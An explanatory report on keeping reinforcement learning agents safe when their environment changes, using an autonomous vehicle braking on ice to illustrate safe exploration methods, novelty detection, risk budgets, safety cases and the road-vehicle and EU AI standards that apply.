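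These tests include a kind of novelty, since the real dynamics differed from those the prior policy was trained on. But the change came before learning started, and the prior policy was cautious enough to handle it. If the vehicle's prior policy meets its budget for every deceleration between 3 and 5 m/s², it is still not guaranteed to meet it on ice.

A change halfway through learning would also undermine the uncertainty penalty, which could stay small when the agent most needs it. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks, and Khan and Šiljak found that this kind of measure can miss a slippery floor. SOOPER also trains its model on all the data since the start, so thousands of dry-road transitions would outweigh the first few from ice.

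The method has limits even in an unchanged world. Its budget applies to expected cost, so a single bad episode can exceed it. It also resets the agent after each episode. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets and constraints on particular states as open problems.

### SageDynX: safe at every step without resets

Prajapat and colleagues address both problems. Their method, SageDynX, keeps the agent within its limits at every step of one continuous run. It maintains a set of plausible dynamics models, which are all those consistent with the data so far. It then plans with two attitudes at once:

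- **Pessimistic about safety.** Under every plausible model, the plan must respect all limits and end in a known safe set, where a known controller can keep the agent indefinitely.
- **Optimistic about information.** Under at least one plausible model, the plan should lead to a state where the models still differ substantially.

The agent may never reach that informative state, because its true dynamics are unknown. If it ends up somewhere else, it can still learn from the difference between the predicted state and the actual one.

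SageDynX stops exploring when the highest reward possible under any plausible model is close enough to a reward that its best safe plan will achieve even in the worst case. This avoids learning details that the task does not need. The agent can also make a new plan as soon as it has useful data, without going back first, as long as a safe way back exists.

The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the agent always stays within its limits and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. Besides the safe set, this guarantee requires smooth dynamics with a known bound on their complexity, a known limit on random disturbances, and fairly accurate knowledge of the dynamics inside the safe set. The guarantee of nearly optimal reward covers only a fixed planning horizon, and Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst disturbance may be overcautious.

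In simulation, SageDynX controlled a drone following a heart-shaped path through disturbed air and a racing car, with ten random seeds each. Its accumulated shortfall relative to a controller that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that didn't learn and one that explored first and pursued the task later. Computing one sequence of commands for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop.

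The braking example shows how a novelty could defeat this method. Suppose the range of plausible decelerations is initially 0.5 to 5 m/s². To be able to stop within 30 m of clear road at the lowest deceleration, the vehicle can travel at no more than √(2 × 0.5 × 30) ≈ 5.5 m/s. After a week on dry roads, the range has narrowed to 3.8 to 4.2 m/s², which raises the speed limit to 15.1 m/s. The road then ices over, and the true deceleration drops to 1 m/s². The original range included this value, but the learned range excludes it, so the vehicle may still travel at 15.1 m/s, a speed from which it now needs 114 m to stop.

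### What a novelty breaks

The three methods rest on similar assumptions:

| Assumption | SafeMDP | SOOPER | SageDynX | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe start | A set of safe states | Starting states from which the prior policy meets the budget | A set in which a known controller can stay | A sloping car park ices over |
| Smoothness | Of the safety values | Of dynamics, rewards and costs | Of the dynamics | An ice patch with a sharp edge |
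| Error model | Gaussian-process intervals | Disagreement within an ensemble | A set of plausible models | Data from dry road make the model confident about ice |
| Safe prior policy | Not needed | Required everywhere | Required inside the safe set | An emergency stop relies on dry-road grip |

None of the three algorithms tests whether its assumptions still hold, so a separate detector would have to. The older design in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) shows how such a test can work. It treats everything the model leaves out as an opponent that pushes the robot towards danger with limited force. The safe set contains the states from which a controller can withstand the worst push. A learned policy may do anything inside this set, and that controller takes over at the boundary.

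A tight limit on the opponent's force gives the robot a large safe set and much freedom to learn. But according to the paper, a limit that is too low can invalidate all safety guarantees. The framework therefore checks during operation whether the robot's behaviour still fits the model. If confidence in the model falls too far, the safe controller steps in earlier, which confines the robot to a smaller set. The paper proves that this smaller set is safe as long as the limit is correct along the set's boundary, even if it is wrong elsewhere. If ice covered the whole road, the limit would be wrong everywhere and the proof would not apply, but earlier intervention would still leave more room to stop.

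### Methods designed for changing worlds

Some newer work includes environmental change in the problem definition. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) extends the CMDP to environments whose dynamics change abruptly and substantially. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an agent may temporarily violate its constraints if the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt.

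Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, estimate a hidden change, such as lower friction, while the agent acts. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance:

ŝ_{t+1} = Σ b_i g_i(s_t, a_t)

Only the weights b_i change during operation, and the program fits them to recent transitions by least squares. If one of the functions described dry-road braking, its weight might fall from 1 to 0.25 on ice. Both the policy and a shield use the new weights immediately, without retraining. The shield predicts the result of several candidate actions, adds a safety margin based on earlier prediction errors, and rejects any action whose result would come too close to danger.

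In simulated navigation tasks, this reduced violations compared with other methods, including when hidden parameters fell outside the training range. However, the guarantee limits the average cost rate and depends on the size of the prediction errors. The weights also reflect only the transitions the agent experiences, so the weight for braking does not change while the vehicle cruises.

Tomashevskiy's LILAC+ goes further towards anticipating danger. It estimates the current conditions, forecasts how they will change, and tightens the agent's constraints in advance. One signal is the ratio

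ρ = (speed at which the agent must adapt) / (speed at which it can adapt)

If the forecast requires a change of 0.4 units per step and the agent has recently coped with at most 0.2, ρ is 2. LILAC+ then lowers the cost it permits at each step:

τ = (B/N) / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1))

B is the remaining safety budget, N the number of steps left, R the predicted risk, and α and β are weights. With B = 2, N = 20, R = 1, ρ = 2 and α = β = 1, the limit per step falls from 0.1 to about 0.033.

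In a simulation of merging onto a motorway, LILAC+ had fewer violations than agents with fixed constraints or none, and earned competitive rewards. But its detector reads the traffic density, the other drivers' aggressiveness and the sensor noise level directly from the simulator. The experiment therefore tests what an agent can do with a correct description of the change, but not how it would obtain one. Tomashevskiy states that the safety properties depend on accurate estimates of the conditions and on at least one safe action being available.

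### Balloch's proposal

Balloch's thesis ends by proposing to combine his methods for exploring and for selecting training data with methods from novelty characterisation and safety-critical systems. His example is a robot surveying the site of a natural disaster, where people cannot safely go or intervene in time. How the robot should approach something new depends on exactly what it is, and a wrong choice could make the mission fail. Balloch expects that agents can learn this skill, because studies of animals closely link exploring new things to safety.

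Balloch also suggests using large pretrained models, which are trained on huge and varied datasets, to judge whether a novelty is safe. A driving policy trained only on dry roads has learned nothing about ice, but a pretrained model might associate a shiny road on a frosty morning with skidding. He argues that the pretrained model's first guess, and its confidence in that guess, would probably be less biased than those of an agent trained for one task, though he does not expect it to separate safe from unsafe novelties in every case.

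The suggestion is more plausible for recognising hazards than for measuring them, because an image of ice does not show whether the vehicle will slow at 1 m/s² or 0.2 m/s². The vehicle loses some time if the model wrongly classifies a harmless puddle as dangerous, but it may crash if the model wrongly classifies ice as harmless. Designers could therefore allow the model's output to make the agent more cautious but never less cautious.

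Balloch presents all of this as future work, and no published system seems to combine all the parts. LILAC+ links a description of the conditions to safety constraints, but receives that description from the simulator. Adaptive Shielding makes its own estimate of the change, but doesn't plan tests to learn more about it. RAPT, the monitor for humanoid robots, diagnoses a failure only after the robot has responded.

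### A possible combination

The published parts suggest a design that would link detection, characterisation and safe exploration. It is a synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. **The alarm shrinks the safe set.** The agent stops relying on what it learned about the old world and returns to a wide range of plausible models. For the vehicle, the plausible deceleration might go from 3.8–4.2 m/s² back to 0.2–5 m/s².
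2. **Characterisation selects what to relearn.** If the steering and the engine still respond normally, the agent keeps that part of its model and reopens only the braking estimate. If it can't tell what has changed, it has to reopen everything, and the safe set may shrink to standing still.
3. **A bounded test collects the evidence.** The agent looks for an action that is safe under every model in the wide range and whose result would differ from one model to another. SageDynX already plans in this way.
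4. **The result restores part of the safe set.** The agent updates the range with data from after the change and permits only what the pessimistic end allows. It can then plan a slightly bolder test, as SafeMDP does at the edge of its safe set.

The first step is the hardest to justify, because a designer has to choose the wide range in advance and a novelty can be worse than anything in it. If the range is too wide, there may be no safe action left. The design also depends on an alarm before the dangerous action, which a detector based only on the dynamics cannot provide while a vehicle is cruising.

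### A test brake with 30 m to spare

Suppose that a camera-based detector raises an alarm about the road surface while the vehicle is moving at 3 m/s, 30 m from the nearest obstacle. The vehicle could test its brakes fully now or wait until it is moving faster. Its stopping distance, v²/(2a), depends on the unknown deceleration a:

| Deceleration under full braking | From 3 m/s | From 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
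| 4 m/s² (dry road) | 1.1 m | 12.5 m |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 4.5 m | 50 m |
| 0.2 m/s² (assumed worst case) | 22.5 m | 250 m |

At 3 m/s the test is safe in all three cases, with at least 7.5 m left. At 10 m/s the same test ends in a collision on ice. The test must use full braking, since gentle braking would not reveal the ice.

The test still rests on the assumption that the vehicle can decelerate at 3²/(2 × 30) = 0.15 m/s² or more; below that, it would hit the obstacle. Exploration cannot remove this kind of assumption entirely, but a slow test needs a much weaker one than a fast test. A test from 10 m/s would require a deceleration of at least 1.7 m/s².

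Suppose the vehicle brakes to a stop and measures a deceleration of 1 m/s². With 30 m of clear road ahead, it can then travel at up to √(2 × 1 × 30) ≈ 7.7 m/s and still stop in time. The worst-case value of 0.2 m/s² would limit it to about 3.5 m/s, while 15.5 m/s would be safe on dry road.

A cautious speed limit would be below 7.7 m/s, since that speed leaves no room for error. The stop takes three seconds and provides ten deceleration readings a second, each with a typical error of 0.5 m/s², so their average has an error of about 0.09 m/s². Using 0.82 m/s², which is two of these smaller errors below the average, lowers the limit to 7.0 m/s.

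The measurement also applies only to the stretch of road where it was made. If the available deceleration can fall by at most 0.02 m/s² per metre, it could be as low as 0.4 m/s² at a point 30 m ahead. Allowing for this lowers the limit to about 6.5 m/s, even if the measurement is perfect. If the ice can suddenly become much smoother, no test made before that point can show that the road ahead is safe, and the vehicle has to keep to a speed based on the worst case.

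The vehicle can set its speed without knowing whether the road is icy or the brakes are weak, because the measured deceleration gives the same stopping distance in either case, provided that the cause does not get worse. It needs to know the cause to decide when to lift the speed limit, since ice melts but weak brakes do not recover by themselves.

There may also be no safe test, for example if the first sign of ice comes when the vehicle is already too close to an obstacle to stop.

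### The case for halting and retraining offline

The alternative to online exploration is to stop the agent, recreate the new conditions in a simulator and train a better policy there. Crashes in a simulator harm no one, and engineers can examine the new policy before it drives on a real road. Online exploration often improves performance more than safety. In SOOPER, for example, the prior policy already met the cost limit, and exploring doubled the race car's reward. An operator who can accept a slow but safe policy for a few days may have no reason to let the agent explore.

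This argument is stronger when many agents are deployed, because the guarantees above hold only with high probability. If each of 100 vehicles explores the ice independently with a 0.1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 10%. If one vehicle explores under supervision and shares the result with the others, the chance is 0.1%.

But an agent can rely on halting only if it can halt safely and its operators can wait. A Mars rover may need to act before instructions arrive. In an example from Turchetta and colleagues, the rover can travel 20 m before it receives new instructions. Engineers also need information from the changed world, such as how slippery the road is, to recreate it accurately in the simulator. If they don't know the grip, they could train a policy for a wide range of grip, but it would be slow on most roads, or they could measure the grip.

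A bounded test can therefore be useful even if the agent does no further learning in the field. The vehicle could brake once from 3 m/s, stay where it stops if that place is safe, and send the measured deceleration of 1 m/s² to the engineers for their simulator.

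## What must be shown before such an agent is put to safety-critical use?

Engineers who have measured the grip and trained a new policy must still convince a regulator, or their own company's safety assessors, that the policy, the detector and the fallback are together safe enough for a public road. Good average results in a simulator are not enough, because the assessors also need to know the conditions in which those results hold and what happens outside them.

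### Hazards, risks and safety cases

A hazard is a potential source of harm. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) gives the example of a canister of gas under high pressure, where the accident to prevent is a violent rupture. A stronger canister reduces the risk, and a pressure release valve reduces it further. For the vehicle on ice, the hazard is that it brakes too late, and the accident is a collision.

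Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. Calculation cannot determine what society accepts, but engineers can turn that judgement into a testable acceptance criterion. For example, they might use traffic statistics to derive a tolerable accident rate per kilometre.

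Any such claim applies only within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the makers specify that the system will work. These can include place, time, weather and properties of the vehicle itself, such as its speed. An ODD for the vehicle might be "public roads in one city, at up to 20 m/s, with an air temperature above 3 °C".

Engineers use a safety case to set out their reasons for believing a system is safe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a safety case as documented evidence together with a structured chain of arguments. The top claim might be that the vehicle is acceptably safe within its ODD. Engineers divide this into smaller claims, such as "the vehicle stops before obstacles on wet roads", until each one rests on a test, a calculation or a stated assumption. An assessor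 can then challenge each step of the argument separately.

### Inside the domain but unfamiliar to the model

An ODD describes what the makers promise, while a policy's competence depends on its training. Hodge and colleagues, who reviewed novelty detection from the viewpoint of safety engineering at the University of York, show how the two can differ. Their example is a car for the European market that recognises traffic signs:

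| Situation | Inside the ODD? | Why the model may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese traffic sign | No | Nobody intended the car to handle it |
| A rare European sign | Yes | Too few training images show it |
| A sign that the training images do show | Yes | The network failed to learn it |

Ice, like the rare European sign, can be within the ODD but new to the agent. If the ODD includes every public road above 3 °C, it includes a shaded bridge where ice remains at 4 °C. If the simulator contained only dry roads, the policy has never encountered such low grip, yet the makers have promised that the agent will be safe on that bridge.

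The vehicle can also leave its ODD without encountering anything novel. If it crosses the city boundary onto a road just like those it trained on, there is no novelty to detect. So besides a novelty detector, the vehicle needs direct checks of its ODD limits, using a map for the city boundary and a thermometer for temperatures below 3 °C.

Hodge and colleagues report that when engineers find situations the training data cover badly, they currently refine the requirements or shrink the ODD. For instance, a vehicle's makers could exclude all icy roads. The vehicle could still encounter ice, though, so it would have to recognise the ice before relying on normal grip.

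They also criticise researchers who treat accuracy at detecting unfamiliar data as a measure of safety. A robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work normally under black ones, although a detector may flag the images as highly unusual. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still leave a serious risk, depending on what happens in the other 1%.

### Five steps and three sources of doubt

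To connect a detector to a safety case, Haider and colleagues propose five steps:

1. **Define the ODD.** Every later claim depends on it.
2. **Understand the possible unknowns.** Nobody can list events that nobody has thought of. Engineers can still work out how an unknown event could appear in the task, for example as strange camera images or as an unusual response to the brakes.
3. **Specify the detector.** It should target the kinds of change identified in the second step. Hodge and colleagues add that its requirements should be measurable, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate. They also want limits on the longest computing time, which few papers report.
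4. **Set the threshold.** A strict threshold suits an application where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.
5. **Choose the fallback.** It may simply do nothing, as with the robot arm that kept still, or it may need a policy of its own.

A safety argument built this way may still not convince an assessor, who could doubt its context, evidence or inference. Haider and colleagues therefore ask for a second argument that explains why the first deserves confidence.

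The *context* depends on the ODD and the list of possible unknowns. If the engineers considered changes in grip but never a delayed speedometer, every later step will have the same gap. Later tests are unlikely to reveal it, because the same engineers choose them.

There must be evidence that the detector finds the changes it should. This is difficult to test because, as Haider and colleagues acknowledge of their own experiments, a disturbance is strictly speaking no longer an unknown unknown once somebody defines it for a test. Good results on five chosen disturbances are evidence about a sixth only to the extent that it resembles them.

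The inference from a working detector to fewer accidents depends on the threshold and the fallback. Even a perfect detector prevents no accidents if its alarm comes too late for the fallback to work. Haider and colleagues examined this link directly in their robot-arm tests, but studies that report only an AUROC do not.

### A risk budget

A risk budget shows how good the detector and the fallback have to be. Suppose, for illustration, that the acceptance criterion allows one harmful event per million hours of operation, that novelties occur once per thousand hours, and that one novelty in ten causes harm if nothing intercepts it. In a million hours, the agent meets 1,000 novelties, of which 100 would cause harm. The system therefore has to intercept at least 99 of those 100 in time, even if the fallback itself never harms anyone.

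Now suppose the detector also raises a false alarm once every ten hours, and each use of the fallback has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, perhaps because another car runs into the slowing vehicle. A million hours then contain 100,000 false alarms, which cause one harmful event on average. This uses up the whole budget, so missing even one dangerous novelty would exceed it.

The general condition is

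N·h·(1 − d·f) + A·q ≤ B

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Harmful events allowed per million hours | 1 |
| N | Novelties per million hours | 1,000 |
| h | Share of novelties that cause harm if not intercepted | 0.1 |
| d | Share of dangerous novelties that raise a timely alarm | To be shown |
| f | Share of those alarms after which the fallback prevents harm | To be shown |
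| A | False alarms per million hours | 100,000 |
| q | Chance that the fallback causes harm after a false alarm | 0.00001 |

If engineers reduce false alarms to one in 40 hours, false alarms use a quarter of the budget. The product d·f must then be at least 0.9925, or about 99.6% each if the detector and the fallback are equally reliable. In practice the requirement is stricter, because accidents in ordinary conditions also use part of the budget. The fallback may also be more dangerous in novel conditions than on a dry road. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm in each of the 900 harmless novelties, those situations would use most of the budget even though they needed no response.

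Current results fall far short of these requirements. PEDM, the best detector in Haider and colleagues' robot-arm tests, had an average true positive rate of 65% when only timely alarms counted. At that rate, even with a perfect fallback, 35 harmful events would remain per million hours. The false-alarm limit is also demanding. At 50 decisions a second, one false alarm in ten hours is one in 1.8 million decisions, whereas the common 99th-percentile threshold allows one in a hundred.

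Slower driving or more varied training can help meet the budget without a better detector. If the vehicle drives slowly enough that only one novelty in a hundred is dangerous, the required interception rate falls from 99% to 90%, before any allowance for false alarms. More varied training has the same effect if it makes novelties ten times rarer. But if novelties are ten times as common as assumed, the required rate rises from 99% to 99.9%. The estimate of N is probably the least reliable number in the calculation, because an operator can count only the novelties that somebody notices.

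A team that wants 95% confidence that its detector catches at least 99% of dangerous novelties needs about 299 independent, representative cases without a miss. A detector that catches only 99% still has a 5% chance of catching 299 in a row. Dangerous novelties come once per 10,000 hours on the road, so collecting 299 would take about three million hours, or 3.4 years for a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night. Engineers can instead stage 299 novelties on a test track or in a simulator within weeks, but the statistical conclusion then holds only if the staged cases represent those the vehicles will meet. More tests of the same kind do not reduce the doubt about whether they do.

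### Standards for road vehicles

The definitions of risk and of the ODD above come from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor. But when the vehicle slides on ice and hits the obstacle, nothing has malfunctioned, since the software runs as written and the brakes press on the discs.

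ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may be in the specification, if nobody wrote down that the vehicle has to cope with ice, or in performance, if the specification covers ice but the policy cannot handle it. The ice is a triggering condition, which turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour.

ISO 21448 separates known scenarios from unknown ones. For known scenarios, developers test sensing, planning and the vehicle's physical responses. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must evaluate the residual risk and document both the evaluation and the validation results. A validation target might be an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The three million hours above would supply this kind of evidence.

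The 2022 edition also added a clause on what to observe in the field after release, and how to evaluate and resolve the problems that emerge. During a trip, the driver or the automated system may have to respond when the vehicle leaves its ODD or when ice blocks a sensor. One expected outcome is a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces risk when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. This corresponds to the fallback in the fifth step of Haider and colleagues' process.

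Haider and colleagues place novelty detection within this framework as a measure that works during operation. But they find the standard abstract, and vague about what acceptance criteria for a particular learning method should look like and how developers can uncover the unknowns.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both earlier standards to AI. It states that AI has too many applications, and changes too fast, for one set of detailed requirements, so developers instead construct an assurance argument for their own project. The guidance applies both when AI controls the vehicle and when it serves as a safety mechanism. The second case is relevant to most detectors in the research literature; PEDM, for example, is a set of neural networks. A safety case that relies on such a detector also needs evidence about the detector's training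 data and failures.

For the operation phase, the document covers collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining and reapproving models. But its section on deriving safety requirements for machine learning concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A requirement such as "miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 images" makes sense for such a model, but a braking policy has no list of correct answers to compare with, and whether one action is safe depends on the actions that follow. ISO lists both this document and ISO 21448 as due for revision.

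### An assurance method for reinforcement learning

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt an existing method to this problem. The original, AMLAS, guides developers of machine-learning components through six stages and produces part of the safety case at each one. The new version, AMLAS-RL, keeps the stages:

1. Set the scope and the system's safety requirements.
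2. Translate these into requirements for the learned component.
3. Plan the data.
4. Train the policy.
5. Verify it independently.
6. Integrate it into the whole system and test it there.

The third stage changes most in AMLAS-RL. In supervised learning, this stage produces datasets, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting. AMLAS-RL therefore calls for a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, who could otherwise tailor the policy to the tests.

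Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, spend little time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The policy passed the developers' 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle:

| Requirement | Limit | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
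|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collide with the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy met all three requirements from random starts but failed two of them near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage. A safety case therefore needs targeted tests, because an average over random situations can hide a difficult one that is well inside the ODD.

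The test results also establish less than they appear to. A success rate of 60.8% over 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 65%, so it does not establish the required 60%. The 57.6% from 250 trials does not clearly establish a failure either. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the tests report an average, and a vehicle that averages 15.5 steps may exceed 20 on many missions.

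The demonstration includes no novel situations. Imrie and colleagues assume the simulator reproduces the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and leave the use of a physical robot to future work. AMLAS-RL does have places where a novelty detector would fit. For instance, the last stage includes a log of erroneous behaviour, which for a reinforcement learning agent must record whole sequences of states. If the log shows a recurring fault, the developers might add a shield.

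The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, also publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems. The latest version adds information specific to reinforcement learning and relates the objectives to AMLAS.

### European law and aviation

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both within the system and in its environment. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

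An agent whose environment changes is close to the case the article describes, and a fallback is a kind of fail-safe plan. A provider could therefore use a novelty detector and a fallback as part of the evidence for robustness, although the article does not mention novelty detection. The article also sets no numerical limit, so the provider would still have to argue what level of robustness is "appropriate".

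The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 15 applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly. The EU has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules for those sectors. For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. That part also requires systems to log events automatically, so that operators can identify risks and monitor performance, and to be designed so that people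 can oversee them effectively.

According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), including systems based on supervised and unsupervised learning. An agent that flew an aircraft without a human partner would fit neither level. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A longer EASA concept paper gives guidance on machine learning for the same two levels.

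*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also addresses the gap between the ODD and what a model has learned, by giving the machine-learning component its own ODD. The paper applies the framework to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, and the resulting ODD is more detailed than others for the same task. For the vehicle, the system's ODD might include "wet roads", while the policy's ODD would state the range of grip in its training, say 3 to 5 m/s² of available deceleration. A measured value of 1 m/s² would then be below a written limit, so nobody would need to decide whether it counts as novel.

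### When the agent keeps learning after approval

All of this evidence concerns a particular policy. Bragg and Habli point out that traditional safety cases rest on predictions about how a system will behave and interact with its environment. If those predictions fail, confidence in the safety argument falls and engineers have to revisit it. An agent that keeps learning can undermine the predictions by itself, because learning may change the choices it makes.

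The simplest answer is to freeze the policy before approval, as Haider and colleagues assume in their process. The policy on the road is then the one that was tested, and engineers can reproduce any accident with the same network. The detector's model of the agent's ordinary behaviour also stays up to date, since the agent does not change. But Hodge and colleagues stress that the environment changes during a system's life, so the safety case has to include evidence that the system will continue to operate safely. When a road becomes icy, for example, the safety case no longer describes the conditions in which the frozen policy is operating.

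Staged updates are a compromise in which the deployed policy stays fixed while the vehicles record what they encounter and engineers retrain a copy offline. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) treats such retraining as the slowest of three timescales for dealing with unfamiliar data, after real-time decisions and the course of a single task. ISO/PAS 8800 provides for such updates through a cycle of retraining, validation, approval and deployment. Hodge and colleagues write that an update can involve the policy, the novelty detector, the ODD and the safety case, and that engineers return to the system's specification after a lasting shift in the data.

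The detector needs an update because it learned what was ordinary from the old policy. Suppose the new policy has learned to brake early and gently on ice. A detector fitted to dry-road driving would raise an alarm whenever the new policy correctly braked this way. Its threshold would also be out of date, so the false alarm rate in the risk budget would no longer apply.

Staged updates help in the illustrative budget by making novelties rarer. If retraining turns half of them into familiar situations, 50 dangerous ones remain per million hours instead of 100, and the required interception rate falls from 99% to 98%. But an update can damage skills the agent already had. Suppose roads are icy for 1% of operating hours, and an update cuts harmful events from 50 to 5 per million hours of icy driving. If it also raises them from 0.2 to 0.8 per million hours on dry roads, the overall rate increases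 from 0.70 to 0.84. Engineers therefore have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones for ice.

An agent that learns continuously changes too often for this much evidence to accumulate. If 100 vehicles share a policy that changes every night, each version accumulates 2,400 hours of driving, about a thousandth of the three million hours required by the earlier calculation. The safety case therefore can't rest on evidence about individual versions. It must show that every policy the learning process can produce stays within acceptable limits.

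Bragg and Habli outline an argument of this kind. They argue that the system is in a safe configuration, that it can change to another without introducing new hazards, and that if it cannot, it can move safely into a fail-safe state. They also discuss dynamic safety cases, in which a program keeps recalculating confidence in the argument during operation. Such a program would need early warning signs, such as a gradual rise in braking errors, because accidents reveal a problem too late. They present only the argument's structure and leave the supporting evidence to later work. The safe exploration methods described earlier could supply some of that evidence, but their guarantees assume a world that does not change while the agent learns.

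Another option is to let only part of the system learn. Haider and colleagues describe an earlier proposal in which a monitor switches control between a learned component and a safe fallback. Its developers argue that only the part that handles failures would need certification. The policy could then change freely while the monitor and fallback stayed fixed, but the safety case would depend entirely on those two parts.

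The AI Act allows some continued learning. Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes through learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

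For the vehicle, a predetermined change might allow the agent to start braking earlier than the approved policy does, at up to four times the original distance, but never later. Before approval, engineers could test both ends of this range and some distances in between. The agent could then adapt to a deceleration of 1 m/s² without a new assessment. Engineers would still have to show that early braking does not cause rear-end collisions. At 0.5 m/s², the vehicle would need a longer distance than the approved maximum.

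Bragg and Habli also warn that excessive constraints on learning can make a system less safe overall. If a frozen policy needs its fallback on every icy morning for a year while an update awaits approval, assessors have to weigh the total risk of those fallbacks against the risk of deploying the update with less evidence.
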